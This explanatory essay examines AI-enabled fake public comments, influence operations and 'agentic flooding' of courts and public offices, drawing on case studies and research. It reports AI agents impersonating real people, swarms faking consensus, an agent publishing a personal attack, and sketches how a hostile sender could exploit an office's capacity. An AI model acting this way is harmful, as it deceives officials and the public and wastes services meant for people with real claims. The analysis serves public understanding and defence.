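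A forger therefore has to fake both the number of letters and their independence. Software has long been able to produce letters in large numbers. Independence was harder to fake because letters from one template look alike, and a clerk who notices can discount the whole batch. A language model can write each letter in a different voice and with a different grievance, and agents can send the letters from different accounts over several weeks, so one operator can now fake both.

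Invented public opinion should work best on elected politicians and the boards they sit on, because politicians have more reason than regulators to care how many people hold a view. American federal agencies must consider every relevant comment on a proposed rule, but they don't have to side with the majority. The Brennan Center notes that regulators tend to discount comments that only state a preference and to favour a few detailed technical ones, often from industry. However, a model can also write comments that look technical.

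### Millions of comments, few commenters

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

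Two sources account for most of the fakes. The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Common Dreams (2021) reports that the campaign ran through a non-profit whose members include AT&T and Comcast, and that it cost $4.2 million. That is about 50 cents a comment. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of the firms made up the responses instead. The Attorney General obtained $4.4 million from three companies, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

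The other source was one college student in California, who wanted to keep net neutrality and used an automated script. He apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. His fakes and the industry's nearly cancelled each other out, so the totals were almost useless as a measure of public opinion. The comments that were probably authentic were much more informative. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* cites text analysis that found only about 800,000 of them, and by some estimates more than 99% of those opposed repeal.

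The FCC repealed the rules anyway, by three votes to two. According to the Attorney General's report, many of the fake comments provided "cover" for the decision. Fake comments can deceive officials about what people want, but an official who has already decided may only need apparent public support to point to, and has little reason to check whether it is real.

The 2017 forgeries were crude. Kreps and Kriner report that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. One campaign built a sentence from eight parts, each with at least three interchangeable phrases, which gives at least 6,561 (3⁸) versions. At least ten comments were submitted under the name "Elvis Presley". Analysts could later identify much of this by looking for repetition.

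In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether machine-written text would get past such checks. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its version of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a federal website was collecting comments on the request. Weiss trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model on earlier public comments and had a program submit 1,001 new ones over four days. He stopped once they made up more than half of the total (55.3% of 1,810) and then withdrew them. After practising on easier examples, 108 people recruited online tried to tell a selection of these comments from human ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

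He wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: deepfake s bot*, that the test took him about a week to set up, and conceded that he could not simply feed data into GPT-2 and get a thousand comments that all passed as human. Forging comments on this scale still took a person with some skill, which is much less true with current models. The people who failed to spot the fake comments were also not officials, who might know better what real comments on Medicaid look like.

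Kreps and Kriner tested officials directly in 2020. They asked students to write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and had GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. The overall reply rate was only two percentage points lower for GPT-3's letters than for the students', and on three of the issues there was no real difference. Some of GPT-3's letters were recognizably machine-written, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

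A reply doesn't prove that an office believed a letter was genuine, because the office may answer all its mail with a standard letter. But such an office has still counted the forgery among its constituents' letters, which is all a forger needs. Neither experiment shows that false letters change decisions, since Weiss withdrew his comments and Kreps and Kriner measured only replies.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

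The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted seven to five to reject rules that would have put a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters to favour electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, though an agenda item usually draws fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

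CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people from its own database. He also said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, although clients were using the tool to write letters elsewhere. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that an environmental campaigner was highly skeptical of this. No published evidence settles whether AI wrote the letters, so the best-known case of an AI company flooding a regulator may not have involved any AI-written letters.

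The evidence that some emails were false is stronger. District staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two had sent their emails and three knew nothing about them. Staff also found several emails that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the district had written.

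Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 letters were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of letters sent without the supposed sender's knowledge would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because a person who discovers a forged letter has more reason to reply than one who sent a real one. Clevinger suggested that people had forgotten about their letters after nearly a year. If the 172 were typical and everyone who didn't reply had agreed to send a letter, then 3 in 172 were false, or about 350 of the 20,000.

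The rest might include many residents who clicked a button to send an email somebody else wrote. Their opinions are real, though expressing them took little effort, and groups on all sides organise letters this way. A campaign becomes deceptive when it uses people's names without permission, or when it is paid for but made to look spontaneous.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said they made a massive difference in turning the tide. Klink runs such campaigns for a living and said this in a sponsored article, so his claim is weak evidence. Members also had other reasons to vote no. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions worries about cost and a federal prosecutor's warning that his office would challenge penalties on gas appliances in court. Klink says almost 40 local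 governments opposed the rules. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, so the emails could easily have been decisive, but nobody can show that they were.

Other campaigns have been much smaller. The San Francisco Bay Area's air district received letters about its own plan to phase out gas water heaters, which would eventually affect 2.8 million homes. At least 85 came from a software company that uses AI and was working for the Bay Area Council, a business group, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reports that at least ten used people's names without their consent. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay.

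The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but Takemura dates the emails to 2025, so the money arrived after at least some of the letters. The council would not say what the money was for. The case does suggest that 85 letters can look like a public outcry where comments are few.

Discarding fabricated comments may not undo their effect. In March 2026, Ohio regulators refused a permit for a large solar farm even though many of the comments against it appeared to be fabricated, according to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Blocks Big Solar Farm, Despite Apparently Fake Public Comments* reports that the regulators acknowledged the suspicious comments but deferred to local governments that opposed the project. If fabricated comments had helped turn those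 governments against the farm, removing the comments from the regulators' file would have come too late. But the governments may have had other reasons, in which case the comments may not have mattered.

### What a swarm would add

In all these cases someone sent a batch of messages and stopped there, whereas a swarm of AI agents would stay and reply to people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt as people respond, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

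Suppose a developer wants a town to drop its limit on building heights, and all he does is give that goal to a swarm of AI agents. On a neighbourhood forum, the swarm could run accounts posing as a retired nurse, a bus driver and a young couple looking for a flat, all of whom have chatted about other things for months. When a real resident shows that the nurse is wrong about traffic, the driver admits the point and brings up rents, because rents got a better response last week. The couple then writes to a councillor and mentions the debate on the forum.

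The main danger is false consensus. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people often adjust their opinions more to what others around them seem to think than to evidence. When many apparently independent voices from seemingly different political camps agree, a reader may conclude that the matter is settled, just as an official can be misled by a pile of letters. Older detection software looked for fake accounts that behaved too much alike, so personas with different habits and writing styles are harder to catch.

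It is easy to overstate how much of this has already happened. Schroeder and colleagues document that language models write persuasive, tailored text and have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit, apparently to get the articles into the training data of language models.

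The swarm as a whole is a prediction, and Schroeder and colleagues describe no case that has all five features. They call the possible harms to democracy "conditional claims", including thousands of personas under one operator, millions of small tests of which wording works best, and a slow change in how a community talks about itself. These claims depend partly on whether social media companies keep rewarding whatever gets attention.

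The most relevant evidence about effects predates AI. During Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this is partly because human operators are expensive and slow, limits that AI would remove. Another explanation is that strangers' posts rarely change anyone's politics. If so, a swarm that only produced more and better posts would achieve little. To do better, it would have to win people's trust over months, and nobody has yet publicly tested whether that works.

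### False crowds for hire

One of the influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 belonged to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

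The agency's software often took one genuine news story and rewrote it with opposite slants for different audiences. The agency had no political agenda of its own and apparently worked for whoever paid. Its timing exposed the operation when, on 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. A swarm that met the definition would have avoided this simple mistake. Anthropic could not establish who had commissioned the articles.

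A second company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating politics in Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, which behaved like ordinary users before the operators used them for manipulation. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts got, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. The operators also invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society groups. They sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

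Invented public opinion can praise decision-makers as well as criticize them. In Kenya, a single operator had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. He used the same template to advertise shops. A minister who took such posts for real public opinion might overestimate the decision's popularity, as might colleagues deciding whether to support the next one.

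The operation that most resembled a swarm supported the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who as far as Anthropic knows did not realise they were talking to an AI. The agent kept memory files and could work without a person directing each session. But the operation was still some way short of full autonomy, because a committee approved the material and managers reviewed it.

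### Pressure on one person

An operation can also target a single person who has power over something its operators want. Anthropic linked one such operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It opposed the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and also addressed the war in Sudan, where UN experts had criticised the UAE's conduct. The operation used about 300 fake social media accounts, but much of its work focused on individuals.

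Its operator compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. He also prepared dossiers against several UN special rapporteurs, the independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, after they had criticised the UAE over Sudan. A dossier can put pressure on an official even if he knows who made it, whereas a false crowd misleads him about other people's views and stops working once he finds out it is fake. The dossier may be entirely true, and giving one copy to a hostile newspaper may be enough to harm him.

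Gathering material about a decision-maker also puts pressure on his interests more than his judgement. A councillor who receives 500 false letters asks whether the town really objects, while a rapporteur who learns that a government is collecting material about her has to consider how it might retaliate for her next report. She may soften the report without changing her mind about Sudan. Such a file can also have legitimate uses. Lobbyists routinely use what they know about a legislator's record and worries to choose the argument most likely to appeal to him. This becomes wrong when they conceal who they represent or use the file to threaten him.

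The two methods can also work together. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to make it easy to harass politicians, journalists and whistleblowers with abuse that seems spontaneous and adapts to the victim's responses. The victim may withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the abuse is organised. A single agent, MJ Rathbun, has already published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, although he did not give in.

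Personal pressure on an official is harder to uncover than invented public opinion. Staff can check letters by writing to the supposed senders, and two county commissioners in North Carolina discovered a problem by replying to emails that the named constituents had never sent. An official under personal pressure may tell nobody, particularly if the file contains something embarrassing. The known cases of personal pressure are therefore probably a smaller share of the total than the known cases of invented opinion, but nobody can say how much smaller.

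The same UAE-directed operation tried a third method, posing as an independent witness. The operator took the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two named people to deliver to the Human Rights Council, with instructions not to mention the UAE in either speech. The council hears such witnesses because it takes them to be independent. It is unclear whether the speeches took place. Anthropic says in its overview that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session, but in the case study it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

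### Small audiences and large decisions

Researchers usually judge an influence operation by how far its message spreads. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, explains that they can seldom measure a change in opinion while an operation is running, because they don't know what it was meant to achieve and many other things affect people's views. But a message has to reach a community before it can change anything there, and observers can track that. His scale has six categories:

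1. The message stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It spreads to several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media repeat it.
5. Celebrities or leading politicians repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence.

Anthropic gave a category to eight of the nine influence operations it described.

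| Operation | What it ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| French agency | About 70 false news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian exiles | Impersonated activist, own broadcasters | 2 |
| Iranian state institutions | Posts on several platforms | 3 |
| Bangladesh | At least 300 invented news stories | 3 |
| UAE-directed operation | About 300 fake accounts | 3 |
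| Central African Republic | Russian-run radio programmes | 4 |

Most of the content got little or no response from real people. The ratings may be too high, since Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in category three but found no evidence that its videos reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds more like category two under Nimmo's definition. State-run radio and television, which existed long before language models, reached the largest real audiences. The low figures do not prove that the method fails, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience and saw only the operators it caught using its model.

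Two experiments help explain the weak response. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

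AI can be very persuasive when people sit down to discuss a subject with it. People pay far less attention to a false news site or a passing comment on X, and the covert chatbot experiment shows that slow, hidden persuasion may achieve little even with regular contact. The experiment did not test false consensus, because each participant dealt with one chatbot rather than a crowd that seemed to agree. A swarm might be more persuasive because it can simulate that crowd. A one-point shift in opinion about a policy could also decide a very close vote, if it carried over to the ballot.

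A campaign aimed at an agency can succeed without changing public opinion. The emails to the Los Angeles board only had to make some of the twelve members who voted think that residents were angry, or give members who already disliked the gas heater rules a reason to vote against them. Two members were enough to change the result of the vote, whereas moving opinion among the district's 17 million people by one percentage point would mean changing roughly 170,000 minds, and the board could still have ignored them.

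Publicity may harm such a campaign, because as more people hear about it, someone is more likely to find their name on a letter they never wrote. The Breakout Scale is therefore an awkward fit. Judged by how far they spread, the Los Angeles emails belong in category one, since they went from one company to one office, but they belong in category six if they changed the vote. The rating depends entirely on whether they did, which is the kind of causal question the scale was supposed to let researchers avoid. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't.

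Success against officials may not last, because officials can learn to distrust their mail. That would protect them from forgers at the expense of residents who really do write. Suppose a flood of honest letters has a 50% chance of arriving if most residents oppose a rule, and a 0.05% chance if most support it. A flood then multiplies the odds of majority opposition by 1,000. Now add a 10% chance that somebody would fake a flood whatever residents thought. The multiplier becomes

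(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0005)

or about 5.5. A one-in-ten chance of forgery removes nearly all of the flood's value as evidence, even when every letter in it is real. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. A company that expects the public to oppose it would gain from making all letters look suspect, and it could do so with forgeries clumsy enough for the office to notice.

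## How requests in bulk overwhelm an office

An official who suspects that a batch of letters is fake can stop treating it as a sign of what the public wants. But the office still has to decide a benefit claim or search for requested records, whatever the official thinks of the sender.

Schmitz and colleagues count a surge of such requests as agentic flooding only if AI agents caused it and it substantially strains the service. This excludes surges that an office can handle and those caused by a change in the law. Flooding is quantitative when more requests arrive and qualitative when each request is longer or more complex. An agent that tells a thousand tenants about a housing benefit they had never heard of increases the number of requests, while one that turns a two-line complaint about a missed bin collection into ten pages of case law makes a request more complex. A model that makes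 things up can do both by producing many long, inaccurate applications.

Agents cause such surges mainly by making requests easier to submit, as in the parking permit example. An agent can read the rules and do the paperwork, and if it runs on a schedule, it can also check for new entitlements and alert its user. It can send a fifth reminder as easily as the first, and keep the whole case on file so that nobody has to explain it again to each new official.

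Agents can also increase the payment a request brings, for instance by including every fact that supports a larger amount, as a good tax accountant does. Businesses have a financial reason to sell this service. Claims management companies already file flight-delay and injury claims in bulk for a share of the payout.

### The arithmetic of a queue

An office that can clear 100 requests a week keeps up if 90 arrive each week. If 110 arrive, its backlog grows by 10 a week. After a year, 520 requests are waiting, and a new applicant waits more than five weeks before anyone opens the file. If arrivals then fall back to 90, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a week and takes another year to clear.

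Longer requests can have the same effect. If 90 still arrive each week but each takes 20% longer to process, the same staff can clear only 100/1.2, or about 83. The backlog then grows by about 7 a week, and a manager who tracks only the number of arrivals will not notice the problem.

Replies can create more work too. In *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025), Kenny Rodrequez, who runs a school district near Kansas City, says that a careful answer to an AI-written complaint sometimes brings another long AI-written email. If one reply in ten produces a new request that takes as much work as the first, 90 original requests a week become 90/(1 − 0.1), or 100, which uses up the office's spare capacity.

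Waits start to rise well before that point. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of requests the office can clear in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. With *μ* at 100 and *λ* at 90, the average is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 95 arrivals it is a full day, and at 99 it is a week.

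Waits rise steeply as an office nears capacity because requests arrive irregularly. In a quiet week staff run out of work, and they can't save the unused hours for a busy one. An office with plenty of spare capacity soon clears the backlog from a busy week, but a nearly full office still has some left when the next busy week comes. If an office can handle 100 requests, going from 90 to 95 adds less than 6% to its load but halves its spare capacity, which doubles the wait. If the number of requests rises 5% from 90 and each also takes 5% longer, the average wait grows from half a day to nearly seven working days.

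The formula assumes random arrivals, handling times that vary widely around a fixed average, and one team working through a single queue that nobody leaves early. It gives a long-run average, which an office receiving 99 requests a week might take years to reach. At 110 arrivals it gives a negative number, which only means no stable average exists. Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that *μ* stays the same. Staff facing a growing pile can work faster, read less carefully or send standard replies, so the strain may appear as worse decisions instead of longer waits.

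### Eighty-four services

Schmitz and colleagues looked for real cases in the same 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. Using a language model with web search, they identified 2,288 services that AI might be flooding with requests. A service entered the dataset only if AI had plausibly made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. A language model did most of the searching and sorting, and a person checked every case before it was added.

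Eighty-four cases from 11 of the countries passed, less than 4% of the candidates. Candidates failed most often because nobody had publicly blamed AI, so the rejected ones may include services that were affected. Nineteen of the cases came from courts and legal services, 10 from complaints to regulators, and 9 from benefits.

Schmitz and colleagues classed 50 cases (60%) as quantitative flooding and 76 (90%) as qualitative, with 42 in both groups. In 34 cases, requests became more complex without a clear rise in number, while the reverse happened in only 8. In 87% of cases, the cause was that language models make sophisticated legal text easy to produce. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, so most agentic flooding so far involves people copying text from chatbots and submitting it by hand.

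The 90% figure partly reflects what officials can see. A forty-page letter citing a made-up court case stands out, while a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. An office that receives more of these forms may attribute the increase to the economy or a new law.

Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not the cause, many separate bodies in different countries and fields would have had to make the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but these bodies are not entirely independent, because their staff read the same news about AI. An agency with a backlog also has some reason to prefer an explanation that does not put it at fault. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time, and in some of those the volume began to rise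 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The dataset therefore cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Schmitz thinks the true number of affected services is probably higher, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. More precise figures have to come from the records of particular services.

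### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-written claims, and that some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Figures for whole states show much smaller increases. The following figures for North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, come from Justiz NRW's official count of claims, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

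| | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 89,384 | 60,671 | 66,308 |
| Claims completed | 77,475 | 66,029 | 62,755 |
| Claims open at year's end | 100,739 | 81,219 | 84,702 |

In 2024 the courts completed about 5,400 more claims than they received. In 2025 they completed about 3,600 fewer than they received, which added nearly 70 claims a week to the backlog. New claims rose by 5,637 and completions fell by 3,274, so the fall in completions accounts for more than a third of the change from a shrinking backlog to a growing one. Longer filings could explain that fall, but so could fewer judges or judges spending more time on urgent applications, and the table has no data on either.

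The 2018 column gives reason for less alarm, because the courts received a third more claims that year, before chatbots were available to write them, than in 2025. The 9% rise in 2025 also started from the lowest total since at least 2014.

New social court cases also rose in Hesse, by almost 20% in 2025, and kept rising in early 2026 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). In Saxony they rose by 8.2% to 15,063, with particular growth in disputes over income support and social assistance, according to Sächsische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*. Claimants in these disputes have money to gain, so easier drafting might well increase the number of cases. The number would also increase if benefit offices refused more people.

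Andreas Ostheimer, the president of the court in Duisburg, is more direct. He writes in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much points to AI as the main reason for a jump in urgent applications, especially in the second half of the year. Yet his court's backlog grew by only 4.4%, and the average length of a case fell from 14.8 months to 13.65. If that average includes urgent applications, which courts have to settle quickly, more of them would lower it even if ordinary claimants waited as long as before. If it doesn't include them, the court seems to have coped rather well.

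People may be turning to chatbots because they can't find a lawyer. A 2026 question to the government in the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites a report that attributes the extra load partly to a shortage of specialist lawyers. Germany has 1,619 lawyers certified in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

### People without lawyers in American courts

American federal courts publish enough data for researchers to test the connection with AI more thoroughly. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases not brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases, but that share rose to 16.8% in the year to September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

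These cases also generate more work. Courts keep a docket, a log of every filing, order and hearing. By the second quarter of 2025, a case with a self-represented party produced 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before late 2022. Because there were more cases and more entries in each, total entries per court rose 158%. Entries also rose 23% in cases where everyone had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

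Shah and Levy looked for AI use directly by running a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, including some written by lawyers. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Shah and Levy acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the rise in cases.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that explanations for the rise in court filings still put too much weight on AI. It points out that filings began to rise in 2021, that household debt has grown, and that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't pay a lawyer. It adds that federal agencies stopped bringing many consumer and civil-rights cases in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. It also questions the reliability of AI detectors, which tend to flag the writing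 of non-native English speakers as AI-generated.

The debt explanation fits the figures poorly. People who get sued are defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which removes much of the worry about it, though not all, because the sample included few complaints by people without lawyers. The retreat of federal agencies is harder to rule out because it happened in the same year as the largest jump.

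Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. The comparison helps somewhat to isolate the effect of chatbots, because prisoners presumably have much less access to them, while a new filing rule or a courthouse backlog would affect both groups. Relative to the petitions, self-representation in ordinary cases rose by 6.6 percentage points by 2025, or 5.7 after an adjustment for the earlier trend. The gap was only 0.3 points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024. Most of the increase therefore came in 2025, when the federal agencies withdrew, and that withdrawal would have affected people outside prison more.

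The types of case affected are better evidence that AI contributed to the rise. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38% in civil-rights suits, which require a long written complaint. In California's small-claims courts, where a one-page form is enough, filings did not rise. If hardship were the cause, small-claims filings should have risen too, whereas easier drafting would make little difference to a one-page form. Zhang and colleagues work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but the court records they used are public. AI is very probably a large part of the explanation, though nobody has measured how large.

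It is less certain that the courts are overwhelmed. Cases take no longer than they used to, and the number that end within 180 days has roughly doubled, to more than 4,000 a quarter. Judges may have had time to spare, or they may be giving each case less time, and the data don't show which. Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden, since Shah and Levy did not find that their cases had become weaker, but strong cases also take up judges' time.

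### Councils, tribunals and records offices

Much of the evidence in Britain comes from staff who handle correspondence. Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, told The Guardian in November 2026 that half the emails her office receives involve AI in some form, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knows of is about 200 pages. Residents also use AI for parking appeals and planning objections. Peters points out in *Drowning in AI tide* that someone could now have AI scan every planning notice within three miles and object to all of them.

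Rodrequez estimates that, because of the extra length, a complaint that once took his staff in Missouri 15 minutes can now take three to four hours, not counting lawyers' time. A school office that gets 20 complaints a week would spend five hours on them at 15 minutes each. If two of the 20 instead took three and a half hours each, the total would more than double, to 11.5 hours.

British figures on volume are less dramatic. New claims by individuals at employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, rose by 28% to 14,000 between April and June 2026, and 70,000 were open at the end of June. Transport for London, which runs the capital's buses and Underground, received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in the year to spring 2026. These figures come from Media Drum World, which used AI tools to compile its summary of The Guardian's report.

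That record was only 5% above the previous one, or about 92 requests a week instead of 87. City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal* reports that the tribunals' open caseload had already grown by 32% in the year to early 2025, when lawyers were just beginning to notice AI-written claims. Fewer cases also ended in spring 2026 than a year before, which would lengthen the queue even if chatbots produced no new claims. Computer Weekly notes that appeals over British benefits have risen by more than 60% since 2022, but the spread of AI over the same years is weak evidence that it caused the rise.

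People can send requests in bulk without AI, as they already do to American records offices. CJR's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) reports that requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act nearly doubled in five years, to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of officers who handle them did not change. Some of the requests came from automated systems. In 2024 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, filed thousands, at times several a minute. Metric Media, a network of more than a thousand partisan news sites, has also filed thousands, for voter rolls, school curricula and other public records.

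Even ten thousand requests would be less than 1% of the federal total, so organised bulk filers explain little of the national increase. They matter much more to the one office that receives their requests. They could add to that office's work by using a language model to dispute every refusal.

### Who is asking

Most people in the 84 cases were acting in good faith and asking for something they might be owed. Local Government Lawyer notes that some have legitimate grievances they used to find too hard to put in writing. The flooding these people cause is a side effect of access they should already have had.

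Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in the wording of complaints by people without lawyers. He classed 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a court form as probably AI-drafted, after subtracting the share his method would have flagged before ChatGPT. These complaints were more likely than others to come from people filing for the first time in his sample, which also suggests that serial litigants are not behind the surge.

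AI seems to have helped these people get into court more than win. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law. This gap is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes changed little overall, because if about 14% of complaints are dismissed at a rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

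Opportunists want something they know they are not owed. In Brazil, people have applied for temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. Commercial intermediaries are harder to classify. In the Netherlands, firms file objections to property tax valuations on behalf of homeowners and have earned fees for doing so. These objections may be sound, but the firms have a reason to file them even when the homeowners would probably not have bothered.

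Organised adversaries want to use up the office's time or force it to act. A few of the 84 cases involve them, including mass challenges to American voters' registrations. Staff often can't tell who is behind a request. Pierre Orbe, a high-school principal in New York City, spent about two weeks answering a legalistic complaint about his phone policy and never established that the sender was a parent. A stated purpose may not help staff tell, since Metric Media's co-founder says his network only wants to keep the government accountable, and an honest journalist would give the same reason.

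### What a hostile sender could exploit

Someone who wants to slow an office down only needs staff to answer their requests. They don't need to be believed, as someone faking public opinion does. Suppose a letter costs five cents to produce and takes three hours to answer, at $30 an hour. The office then spends $90 on it, 1,800 times what the sender spent. The sender loses almost nothing if the request fails, because the aim was to make the office do the work.

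An attacker doesn't have to send as many requests as the office can handle. An office that clears 100 requests a week and receives 90 reaches its limit with only ten more. Honest users may already have used up that spare capacity, in which case a small campaign can have a large effect and be hard to notice among everyone else's letters. An attacker could also time a campaign for the weeks before an election or a planning decision, when even a short delay matters.

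An office is easier to overwhelm when it has a legal duty to respond, because it can't protect itself by ignoring people. The NRV, an association of German judges, warns that courts must carefully examine AI-written submissions too, and that claimants may wait longer as a result (NRV (2026)). A lawyer who represents American schools told Prothero that schools have to process an AI-written complaint like any other. Britain's information regulator treats AI-drafted requests as valid, and Media Drum World reports that it expects authorities to answer them in the usual way, apart from exceptions such as organised campaigns. An MP's office has more freedom, and one has stopped replying to automated campaign emails.

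If an office that is behind misses a deadline, the requester may be able to appeal, which creates more work. Shah and Levy expect government agencies to face a similar problem when they are sued, because plaintiffs' drafting costs have fallen while the agencies' cost of responding has not.

### Thirteen factors, one court

Schmitz and colleagues offer a 13-factor risk matrix for judging how exposed a particular service is. The first five factors concern how likely flooding is, and the other eight concern how bad it would be. Schmitz and colleagues did not use the matrix to rate their 84 cases, so the assessment below, of a benefit claim in a German social court, is only an illustration.

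| Factor | Social court claim | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What agents can do | Models write fluent legal text | Raises |
| 2. Who can use them | Free chatbots are enough | Raises |
| 3. How well the service's interface suits them | The court accepts very long free text | Raises |
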